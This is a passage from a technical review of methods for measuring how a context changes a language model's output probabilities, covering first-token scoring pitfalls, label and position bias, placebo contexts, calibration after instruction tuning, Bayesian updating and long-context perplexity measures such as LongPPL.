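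A simpler approach is to add the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing, then compute the KL divergence over the meanings. In the email example, the divergence is 0.76 nats when the two spellings count as separate answers and 0.12 nats when they count as one, so most of the apparent influence was a change of spelling. Ten samples are too few to estimate these probabilities, because they only give estimates in multiples of 0.1.

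### Length, spaces and token boundaries

Response length has little effect on a comparison that scores one fixed string under two prompts, but it matters much more when a researcher asks which of several answers became the highest-scoring. Holtzman and colleagues compared three scoring rules on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. The table gives the model's accuracy under each rule, in per cent.

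| Dataset | Summed log probability | Mean per token | Relative to a neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |

Each rule performs best once, by up to 20 percentage points. If a context seems to change a model's preferred answer under only one rule, that is weak evidence that the model used the context.

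A context can also change how long the model's answers tend to be. After a document written in full sentences, a model may begin its answer with "The head office is in" instead of "New York". The probability of starting with "New York" then falls, even though the model still gives that answer a few tokens later.

Token boundaries can cause even larger errors. Many tokenisers, which cut text into tokens, attach a space to the word after it, so "B" with a leading space and "B" without one are different tokens. Suppose a prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model gives a probability of 0.8 to the version with the space and 0.001 to the one without. Adding a context that puts answers on separate lines might raise the second probability to 0.5. A researcher who scored only the version without the space would report a shift of 6.2 nats, even though the model may have preferred B both with and without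 the context.

The remedy is to check which tokens the model produces, add the probabilities of both versions of the answer, and keep the characters just before the answer identical in the two prompts. Scoring the full answer rather than only its first token also helps distinguish names such as "New York" and "New Jersey", which begin with the same token.

### When the first token is not the answer

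Many tests of chat models ask a multiple-choice question and compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token. This method fails if the model would have begun with "Sure" or declined to answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) checked whether the letter with the highest first-token probability matched the option each model chose in its written response. The two differed on 51.4% of MMLU questions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter one. For three Mistral models, the figure ranged from 9.0% to 15.1%.

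On a set of opinion questions, asking the models to start with a single letter usually reduced the disagreement between their first-token and written answers, but showing them an example of the format often increased it. When the example ended with "Answer: C", first-token scoring selected C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked for a letter first. The model's written answers were spread much more evenly, so the uninformative letter in the example had shifted the measured probability far more than it shifted the written answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found that written answers changed less than first-token answers when the prompt changed, except in a Mistral model where the two mostly agreed.

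These models date from 2023, but newer ones also strongly favor certain openings. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) measured the first tokens that Gemma 4 31B, an instruction-tuned model, gives on school mathematics problems. The most likely first token had a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth most likely about 0.0000003. Forcing the model to start with one of the less likely tokens hardly changed its accuracy. In the base version, which had no instruction tuning, accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely first token to 55% with the twentieth. The tuned model's first-token probabilities therefore mainly reflect a habit of phrasing, though these results don't measure how often first-token scoring and written answers disagree.

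For open-ended number choices, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* reports the total probability that models give to valid answers written as a bare number. This total ranged from 0.21 to almost 1 in the instruction-tuned set-ups kept for the main analysis. For one Mistral model it was below 0.0001, even though the researchers had prefilled the response, meaning they supplied its beginning so that the answer should come next.

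Researchers often hide this problem by dividing the probability of each option by the total for all the options. If "yes" has a probability of 0.00008 and "no" has 0.00002, this gives "yes" 80%, but the model would almost never begin with either word. Reporting the total probability of all valid answers, with and without the context, shows when this has happened. Letting the model write full responses under both prompts also shows whether they shift in the same direction as the probabilities. The software that reads these responses needs testing too. On the opinion questions, Wang and colleagues found that simple string matching identified the chosen option correctly 55% of the time, while a model trained for the task was correct 99% of the time.

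Results can also vary with the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's text from the model's in training. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B gave the correct token the highest probability on 84.5% of multiple-choice questions without the template and 91.0% with it. On a version of the task with symbols, the share rose from 33.5% to 80.5%. If only one condition uses the template, its effect could easily be mistaken for an effect of the context. Even if both use it, a document may have a different effect in the system instructions than in the user's message.

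### Preferred labels and positions

A model may favour "yes", "positive" or option A even without any relevant information. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3, when prompted with a few labelled examples, was biased toward labels that were frequent in the prompt or appeared near its end, and toward words that were common in its training text. In one case, it labelled almost 90% of film reviews negative because the last of four examples was negative, even though the other three were positive. Reordering one set of examples could change accuracy from 54% to 93%.

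To measure the bias, they replaced the review with "N/A", which should favour neither label. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. To correct for this, they divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A". If a review has 0.55 for positive and 0.45 for negative, the adjusted scores are 0.89 and 1.18, so the prediction becomes negative. This correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. They called it contextual calibration, although it is meant to remove a bias from the prompt rather than to make the model's probabilities match how often it is right.

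A constant preference for "yes" over "no" cancels out when a researcher compares the log odds of "yes" with and without a document. But Zhao and colleagues found that the preference depends on the rest of the prompt, so adding a document may change it. The researcher can estimate that change by replacing the question with "N/A" in both prompts. If the document raises the log odds of "yes" by 1.2 with the real question and by 0.8 with "N/A", the change in preference could account for two thirds of the increase.

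If a document makes the model favour option C whatever its content, this could look like use of the document when the options stay in one order. The usual remedy is to shuffle the options and average the results by content rather than by letter, which removes a preference for a position. Wang and colleagues presented each question in ten different orders.

### Layout and placebo contexts

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) compares prompts that differ in details such as spacing and separators (a semicolon between a passage and the word "Answer", for example). Model performance varied widely between versions that human readers would treat as equivalent.

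Larger changes to the template have large effects too. Holtzman and colleagues tried 15 templates for classifying film reviews with the largest GPT-3. Average accuracy was 72.5%, with a standard deviation of 15.7 percentage points. Their correction for rare strings raised the average to 74.8% but reduced the standard deviation only to 14.0, so most of the variation between templates remained.

Adding a context always changes the layout, because it makes the prompt longer and puts new text before the question. A placebo context measures the effect of these changes. Suppose adding a contract to the prompt raises the log probability of the right answer by 2.0 nats, and adding a contract of the same length and format about an unrelated deal raises it by 1.5. The difference is

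$$\log P(y \mid c_{\text{real}}, q) - \log P(y \mid c_{\text{placebo}}, q) = 2.0 - 1.5 = 0.5 \text{ nats}$$

The real contract made the answer 7.4 times as probable as it was without any context, but only 1.6 times as probable as it was with the placebo. The run without context cancels out when the real contract is compared with the placebo, so only 0.5 nats can be credited to the contract's content. Some of that may be contextual entrainment if the answer word appears in the real contract but not in the placebo.

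Effects of this size do occur. Niu and colleagues found a rise equivalent to about 0.9 nats on their language questions after an irrelevant statement.

One placebo is usually not enough. If three unrelated contracts raised the answer's log probability by 0.9, 1.5 and 2.1 nats, their average would still be 1.5, but the real contract's 2.0 would be within their range, so the researcher could not rule out that any contract might have had the same effect. Repeating the comparison with other questions and several layouts would show whether the extra 0.5 nats is consistent.

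A placebo may also carry information of its own. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, the model leaned toward saying that the sentence answered the question, perhaps because the two texts were identical. Using random words instead of "N/A" also failed to remove the bias on this task. An ordinary document on another subject may mention a rival answer or make the model more likely to say that it doesn't know. Researchers should therefore check which answers each placebo makes more likely before treating it as neutral.

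### Would it be better to ask the model?

Despite these distortions, the evidence mostly favours measuring probabilities over asking the model for its judgement. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested knowledge of language and found that models did worse when asked about a sentence than when the researchers scored the text directly. The answers also became less consistent with the direct scores as the question moved further from predicting the next word. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) attributes such failures to the extra demands of the task, since a model may be able to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones but unable to answer a question about grammar.

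Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested this with pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". For base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models, the more plausible sentence had the higher log probability in 71 to 82% of these pairs, and in 93 to 97% of pairs where one sentence was impossible, such as "The laptop bought the teacher". When the models were asked questions instead, two of the three performed at chance with every question the researchers tried.

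Asking the model directly worked better than comparing log probabilities in one case. When the instruction-tuned Mistral model had to choose between the two sentences, it was right for 84% of the nanny pairs, compared with 73% using its log probabilities. With a different wording of the question, its accuracy was no better than chance.

Most of these questions were also scored by probability, by comparing "1" with "2" or "Yes" with "No". Kauf and colleagues were therefore comparing two uses of probabilities, and label preferences can affect only the one in which the model is asked a question. In one test, a model had to favour "Yes" for the plausible sentence in a pair and "No" for the implausible one. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs, and always favouring "Yes" would succeed on none. The base Mistral model scored 14%, which suggests that a preference for one label was part of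 the reason it scored below chance.

Direct scoring has its own confounds. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people more often write about one moon. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) use this example in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* to argue that a string's probability depends on both how likely its message is and how well formed it is. They recommend comparing sentences that have nearly the same message and differ by a single error. The pairs in Kauf and colleagues' study were similarly matched, differing only in word order or in one word. Their results therefore support using log probabilities for closely matched comparisons, but are much weaker evidence about comparisons between answers that differ in length, wording or format.

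## Do the probabilities have to be calibrated?

Controls for copying and format make it safer to conclude that a context changed a model's output, but the probabilities may still be poor estimates of how likely an answer is to be right. A chat model may assign a probability of 0.97 to answers that are right only 70% of the time. Researchers can still detect influence with miscalibrated probabilities, but calibration matters when they interpret the size of a shift as a change in belief, compare shifts between models, or ask whether a model changed its answer by the right amount.

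### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8, 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into $M$ bins by probability, find the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share that were correct, and average the gaps:

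$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. In one bin, 60 answers have an average probability of 0.9, and 45 of them (75%) are right. In the other, 40 answers have an average probability of 0.6, and 26 of them (65%) are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11.

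A model can have a low ECE even if its probabilities do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gave 0.25 to every option of every four-option question would have an ECE of zero.

### The effect of post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt listed the lettered options. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples, but got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

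These models had learned only to predict text. Developers usually then train such models further to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for the finding that this later training harms calibration even when it improves accuracy.

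The same pattern appears in newer open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, using the probabilities of the answer letters. It ran the tuned versions with and without the chat template. The table gives the ECE.

| Model | Base | Tuned, no chat template | Tuned, with chat template |
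|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but roughly tripled the average expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.06 to 0.19. The chat template added nearly 0.03 more to the ECE. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Kadavath and colleagues, who scored only each model's top answer and put equal numbers of predictions in each bin, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored all four options and used bins of equal width.

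In another test, they showed each model an answer and asked whether it was correct. The probability of "true" was 0.16 higher on average when the answer was in the model's own turn of the conversation than when it was in the user's. A researcher who moves text from one turn to the other could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the text.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect base models to be calibrated. These models are trained to minimise cross-entropy. If an answer is right 70% of the time and the model gives it a probability of $p$, the average loss is $-0.7 \log p - 0.3 \log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. Reinforcement learning need not favour calibration. If the reward is one point per correct answer, the best strategy is to always give the answer most likely to be right, so training pushes $p$ toward 1.

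Further training can also improve calibration if it has the right objective. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on prompts that asked for random samples from mathematical distributions, and the models became better at sampling from distributions not used in that training. Calibration in this sense concerns whether outputs follow a requested distribution, not whether answers are right.

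### Detecting a change

A next-token probability is how often the software would pick that token when sampling at a temperature of 1, even if the model is wrong about the world. If a notice raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.97, the model will now almost always answer "Paris". That change shows that the notice influenced the output, even if the meeting is actually in Rome.

A correction may also change individual probabilities a lot but have little effect on the difference between them. In the "airplane" example from Richardson and colleagues, correcting for plausible alternatives multiplies the token's odds by more than 50 in both sentences but reduces the 5.1-nat gap between the sentences by only 0.14 nats.

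### Choosing a scale

The size of a change depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a context adds 1 to the log odds of an answer, which multiplies its odds by about 2.7. The table shows the result for three starting points.

| Probability without the context | Probability with the context | Change in probability | Log-probability shift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0027 | 0.0017 | 1.0 |
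| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The context has its largest effect on the uncertain answer when measured in probability, and on the unlikely answer when measured in log-probability. The answer that started at 0.99 barely changes on either scale, because even strong support can hardly raise a probability that is already so close to 1. This is called saturation. The average log-probability shift over many questions that the model can already answer will therefore be small, even if every context would have persuaded a less certain model.

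Log odds avoid this because they also depend on the probability of being wrong, which falls from 0.01 to 0.0037 in the last row. But they can make a change look large when it barely affects the model's answers. A rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds 4.6 nats to the log odds, although the model would give the same answer almost every time either way.

When there are two rival answers, a convenient measure is their logit difference. The total in the softmax formula cancels, so for single-token answers $a$ and $b$:

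$$z_a - z_b = \log P(a) - \log P(b)$$

The logit difference between two answers doesn't saturate, and it stays the same when a third answer takes probability from both in equal proportion. For the same reason, it can fail to reflect a large effect. If a context raises "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.2 and "Lyon" from 0.04 to 0.4, the logit difference is unchanged, even though both became ten times as likely.

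Log odds and logit differences measure the strength of evidence better than probabilities do, because equally strong evidence should produce the same change whatever probability the model starts from.

### Temperature and comparisons between models

Changing the temperature rescales the logits and the differences between them. A context that changes a logit difference by 3 nats at a temperature of 1 changes it by 1.5 nats in the same direction at a temperature of 2.

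Changing the temperature can reverse whether a context raises or lowers the log probability of a single token. Suppose tokens A, B and C have logits of 0, 2 and 0, and a context changes these to 0, 1.8 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of A falls slightly, from 0.107 to 0.102. At a temperature of 0.5, it rises from 0.018 to 0.022, because a low temperature gives more weight to the leading token, B, whose logit fell.

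Post-training can have a similar effect to lowering the temperature. Suppose a context moves the log odds of an answer from −1 to 1 in a base model, so its probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73. If tuning triples the gaps between logits, the same context moves the log odds in the tuned model from −3 to 3, and the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.95. Measured in log odds, the tuned model seems to respond three times as strongly, but it may have learned nothing new about how to use the context.

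The standard way to correct poor calibration is temperature scaling. Researchers find the temperature at which a model's probabilities best fit its results on questions with known answers, then apply it to all the model's probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that this made their RLHF models fairly well calibrated on several tests. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes it as often more effective than methods applied during training. But a single temperature can't correct errors that differ between subjects, and the best temperature may change when a document is added to the prompt. Before comparing how much context shifts two models' probabilities, a researcher would ideally check both models' calibration with and without the context.

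The same probability can correspond to very different accuracy in different models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) grouped answers to medical exam questions by probability. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. If a document raised an answer's probability to 0.96 in both models, that probability would be a much less reliable sign of a right answer in GPT-3.5.

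Mohammed and Niculae did not compare the size of CXMI (the average shift for human translations) across their translation systems, because one system had a different number of parameters, which could have affected the probabilities it learned. They relied mainly on whether CXMI was positive or negative. Similar caution applies to the susceptibility scores that Liu, Du and colleagues reported for 14 models, since some of the variation between models could come from how sharply each one concentrates its probability.

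### How far should the probability move?

Bayes' rule gives a standard for the right amount of change. In terms of odds, it multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. With logarithms, this becomes a sum:

$$\log \frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(\neg h \mid e)} = \log \frac{P(h)}{P(\neg h)} + \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \neg h)}$$

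Suppose a model gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.2, which is odds of 0.25. It then reads a test result that occurs 45% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the new odds should be 2.25 and the new probability 0.69. If the model instead moves to 0.95, its odds are 19, as if the likelihood ratio were 76. Its log odds have then risen by 4.3 nats instead of 2.2, about twice as much as they should have.

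Poor calibration can look like this kind of overreaction. If tuning had doubled all the log odds of a model that updated perfectly, its probability would go from 0.06 to 0.84, which is also about twice the correct change in log odds. But that model would also have been too confident before it read the evidence, so the starting probability helps distinguish a general scaling error from a mistake about the evidence.

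Finding the right likelihood ratio is difficult because, outside textbook problems, nobody knows exactly how probable a document would be if a claim were false. *BASIL* (2025) avoids this problem by asking the model for the prior, the two likelihoods and the probability after the evidence. It then compares that final probability with the one Bayes' rule gives from the prior and likelihoods. This tests whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

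Models may also judge the strength of evidence poorly. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that asking a model directly for a log-likelihood ratio gave inflated values, often in the wrong direction. Asking the model to rate from 0 to 10 how typical the evidence would be under each hypothesis worked better.

### Do models update correctly?

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured updates using the log probabilities of whole answers. In one of their examples, the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, but the prompt reports that a calculator gave 137. Before showing each wrong answer, they measured its margin, meaning its log probability minus that of the true answer. They measured the margin again afterwards, and fitted this formula:

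$$\text{final margin} = \beta \times \text{initial margin} + \text{effect of the report}$$

A Bayesian model should have a $\beta$ of 1 by their benchmark. If 137 was 4 nats more plausible than 152 before any report, reporting either number should preserve that 4-nat advantage. With a $\beta$ of 0.4, the advantage would shrink to 1.6 nats. Across nine models, $\beta$ ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. In every model, $\beta$ was lower when the number came from a tool than when it came from the user, and for one small Gemma model it was zero with a tool.

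This test doesn't depend on a model's overall temperature, because rescaling both margins equally leaves $\beta$ unchanged. However, a $\beta$ below 1 can be justified. If a source tends to make plausible errors, it is more likely to report 137 by mistake than 152, so a report of 137 is weaker evidence that the answer is 137. A Bayesian model that expected such errors would have a $\beta$ below 1. A $\beta$ of zero is harder to justify, because the calculator's errors would have to match the model's own almost exactly.

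In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) instead used real outcomes as the standard. They gave models the results of biological experiments one at a time and asked after each for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. The models stated these probabilities in words, so the results don't directly apply to token probabilities.

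For each result, Igoe and colleagues compared the change in the model's log odds with how much more often such hypotheses turned out to be supported. A slope of 1 means the updates were the right size on average, and a lower slope means they were too large. Every model had a slope below 1. An untrained Qwen3 model, answering without written reasoning, had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better but still overreacted. Random fluctuations in the stated probabilities would also lower the slope, so a low slope doesn't show that models always move too far in the right direction.

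Training the Qwen model to give accurate probabilities raised its slope to 0.89. Another version, trained as a classifier, had the most accurate probabilities overall but a slope of only 0.41. Good calibration across a whole test therefore does not guarantee that each update is the right size.

Models may underreact when the evidence is a long series of similar examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a model's log odds with a formula in which the total weight of the examples grows more slowly than their number. A Bayesian would count each independent example in full. The researchers chose this formula to fit earlier findings on learning from examples, so it is more a description of how models behave than an independent test of whether they underreact.

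A model can give a correct probability and still handle evidence badly. A Bayesian who starts with no view about a coin gives the next head a probability of 0.5 after seeing either one head in two tosses or 20 heads in 40. One more head should raise this to 0.6 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this difference to measure how much evidence a model's prediction is worth. They showed models earlier tosses, added new ones, and compared how the earlier and new tosses affected the prediction.

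For a Bayesian, 64 earlier tosses should count as much as 64 new ones. Across nine open models, the earlier tosses counted as much as 20 to 53 new ones when the prompt listed every toss, and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion. These estimates are ratios, so compressing all of a model's probabilities by the same factor doesn't change them.

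The result also depends on which kind of probability is measured. In Llama 3.1 8B, the token probability of heads on the next toss closely followed a list of past tosses but barely changed when the coin's bias was stated. When Li and colleagues instead asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses, stating the bias had a large effect in all three smaller models. The researchers had to use sampled estimates for the three largest models, so those results don't come directly from token probabilities.

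### Does a longer context make models overconfident?

A context could raise a model's confidence more than its accuracy. Suppose a report raises a model's average probability for its answers from 0.6 to 0.9, while its accuracy rises only from 60% to 65%. The report influenced the model, but most of the extra confidence would be unjustified.

The most direct evidence comes from ordinary text. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) gave four base models increasing amounts of the text before a passage. They compared the entropy of the models' predictions, which is the average surprise those predictions imply, with the actual surprise. The two fell together and stayed close as the context grew. If longer contexts had caused overconfidence, the entropy should have fallen faster than the actual surprise.

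Lufkin and colleagues caution that this isn't a test of calibration, because overconfidence in some places could cancel underconfidence in others. Their models also had no instruction tuning, and the added text came from the same document as the passage. These conditions are very different from those of a chat model that receives ten loosely relevant search results.

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate whether they could answer a question correctly. The estimates rose when the prompt included a relevant source and changed appropriately when mathematical problems came with misleading hints, but they were often poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. A researcher could test whether long contexts make a chat model overconfident by measuring its ECE on the same questions with no context, with relevant documents and with placebo documents of the same length. If confidence rose with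 the placebos but accuracy did not, length or format alone would be enough to make the model overconfident.

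## Can a model process information without the measured probability moving?

A log-probability shift near zero is weak evidence that a model ignored the context. It shows only that the context barely changed the probability of one response to one query. The model may still have processed the information, and a different test might show that the information affects its output.

### When the context confirms the answer

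Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.97 without context. Adding a sentence that states the relevant fact raises the probability to 0.98, while adding a false sentence in nearly the same words lowers it to 0.25.

| Context | Probability of the right answer | Log probability | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | −0.03 | 3.5 |
| True fact | 0.98 | −0.02 | 3.9 |
| False fact | 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.1 |

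Adding the true fact raises the log probability by 0.01 nats. No context could have raised it by more than 0.03, because the probability is already close to 1 without the fact. Swapping the true fact for the false one lowers the log probability by 1.37 nats, more than a hundred times as much. The difference is smaller in log odds but doesn't disappear, since deleting the true fact changes the log odds by 0.4 and swapping it changes them by 5.0.

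As with the document about the French capital, a researcher who only deleted the sentence would have missed the answer's sensitivity to it.

In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the model gave the word "run" a 0.93 probability of meaning "move fast by using one's feet" before it saw any example sentence. A sentence about running on a forest trail could therefore add at most 0.07, while sentences about baseball or running a company produced high scores for their own meanings. The trail sentence was just as clear, but it supported the meaning the model already favored.

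### Why swapping often works better than deleting

When a researcher deletes a well-known fact from the prompt, the model can still supply it from training. Replacing it with a false fact creates a conflict with that training, so the probability can change if the model takes the sentence into account. Replacement also keeps the prompt's length and layout almost the same, which deletion does not. Its advantage over deletion is smaller for facts the model could not have learned, such as the place of an invented meeting, because the model cannot supply those from training once they are deleted.

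Deletion also changes the input by an amount that nobody chose. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make this argument about neurons, the individual units inside a network. They gave models pairs of true and false statements that differed in a single detail. If a neuron's activation is $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on the other, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$, then setting the activation to a value $v$ amounts to a dose of

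$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values on the two statements, and −1 gives it its value on the other statement. Setting a neuron to zero, a common way to "remove" it, can therefore be a different dose for different neurons. If a neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, changing the 6 to zero is a dose of −2, which pushes it well past its value on the false statement and more than reverses the signal. If the activations are 2 and −2, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of 0, which removes the signal.

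Deleting a sentence from a prompt has a similar problem. In the table above, the midpoint between the results with the true and false facts is a log odds of 1.4, or a probability of 0.80. Deletion leaves the log odds at 3.5, much closer to the result with the true fact, so it is not a neutral comparison.

Swapping can mislead too, because the false sentence names a rival answer, and contextual entrainment could raise that answer's probability even if the model ignored the claim. The researcher can check this by putting the rival's name in a sentence about something else. If the right answer's probability then falls only from 0.98 to 0.95, most of its fall to 0.25 with the false sentence must have another cause, probably the false claim.

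A swap can also fail to detect processing. A model may process the sentence "The capital of France is Lyon," treat it as false, and still give "Paris" a probability of 0.97. Asking "According to the text, what is the capital of France?" would help distinguish this model from one that did not process the sentence.

### When the effect is somewhere else

A query tests only the information needed to answer it. If a notice says that a meeting is in Paris at nine o'clock, changing "nine" to "ten" should have no effect on the answer to a question about the city. To test whether the model used the time, the researcher has to ask about the time as well.

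In a model that reads from left to right, the vectors at the notice's tokens can't depend on a question that comes later. They are the same whether the question is about the city or the time, apart from tiny numerical differences. So if the model can answer the question about the time, those vectors must also contain the information needed to answer it when the question is about the city. Only the vectors at later positions, where the model processes the question and produces its answer, can differ.

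Even with a suitable query, the context may change the probabilities of tokens that nobody measured. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.5 with and without a document, but "Lyon" falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and "Madrid" rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.42 nats, even though the probability of "Paris" is the same. Cífka and Liutkus use the KL divergence because the probability of the actual next word doesn't measure changes in other plausible continuations. Their measure still covers only one position, so at the first word of an answer it can miss a change in the explanation that follows.

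Opposing effects can also cancel out. The content of a notice might raise the log probability of "Paris" by 2 nats while its formal style lowers it by 2, because the model now tends to begin with "The meeting will take place in", so the total shift is zero. A placebo notice in the same style would lower the log probability by 2 nats, so comparing the real notice with the placebo would reveal the content's 2-nat effect.

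Effects can also cancel across prompts, as they did for the manifesto definitions, so researchers should report the spread of the shifts as well as their mean.

### Averages over long documents

Averaging over tokens hides even more in a long document than in a single sentence. Suppose a report has 10,000 tokens, and distant text raises the log probability of 100 of them by 3 nats each. Those 100 tokens each become about 20 times as probable, but the mean rises by only 0.03 nats and perplexity falls by about 3%. Cífka and Liutkus found that large changes for single tokens were sparse, especially at long context lengths. In one passage, the word "owl" much earlier in the text helped the model predict "birds".

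*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) argues that a model can get a low perplexity on a long text without understanding it, because nearby words are enough to predict most tokens. Developers had used low perplexity to support claims that their models could handle very long inputs.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, traced the problem to averaging. They used LongEval, a test in which a model must find a number in one of many labelled lines. Most of the expected answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number requires information from the distant line. For two models, the perplexity of the number's tokens closely tracked accuracy, while the perplexity of the other tokens hardly tracked it.

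Ordinary documents don't come with the important tokens marked, so Fang and colleagues select them with a log-probability shift. For each token $x_i$, an evaluator model computes the log probability after the full preceding text $l_i$ and after only the most recent part of it, $s_i$, which is about 4,096 tokens long:

$$\text{LSD}(x_i) = \log P(x_i \mid l_i) - \log P(x_i \mid s_i)$$

A token counts as a key token if this long–short difference is above 2, meaning that distant text makes the token more than about 7.4 times as probable, and its log probability with the full text is above −2, a probability of about 0.135. The second condition excludes tokens that remain hard to predict even with the full text. On LongEval, the difference alone separated answer tokens from other tokens with 85.6% accuracy, and both measures together reached 98.2%.

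LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens only. Fang and colleagues computed it on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens and compared it with scores on three long-context benchmarks. Lower perplexity is better, so a good measure should have a correlation close to −1 with the benchmark scores.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
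| LongPPL with graded weights | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL with a strict cut-off | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

The evaluator in these results was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked about as well, but letting each model select its own key tokens did not work as well. A model that makes little use of distant text would probably miss many of the tokens that depend on it.

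LongPPL is better evidence about a model's general ability than about its use of a particular document. The evaluator model runs both with and without the distant text, but the model under test runs only with it, so a model that had memorised a report in training could predict the key tokens without using the earlier pages. A token may also depend on distant text only because a name appeared there, and entrainment could explain that dependence.

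### How well has LongPPL held up?

The best independent support comes from Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*. They trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with small differences in architecture but the same training data and tokeniser. LongPPL correlated closely with both RULER and another benchmark, HELMET, and differences in data or tokeniser can't explain these correlations. The models' ordinary loss at the end of long-context training explained only 6% of the variation in HELMET scores.

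Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, computed LongPPL for 109 training configurations. A formula based on model size and the amount of training predicted the logarithm of LongPPL for larger models with an average error below 2%. RULER scores also improved with more long-context training. Qiao and colleagues separately track tokens that distant text makes less probable. Ordinary perplexity combines these losses with the gains on other tokens, so here too opposing effects can cancel out.

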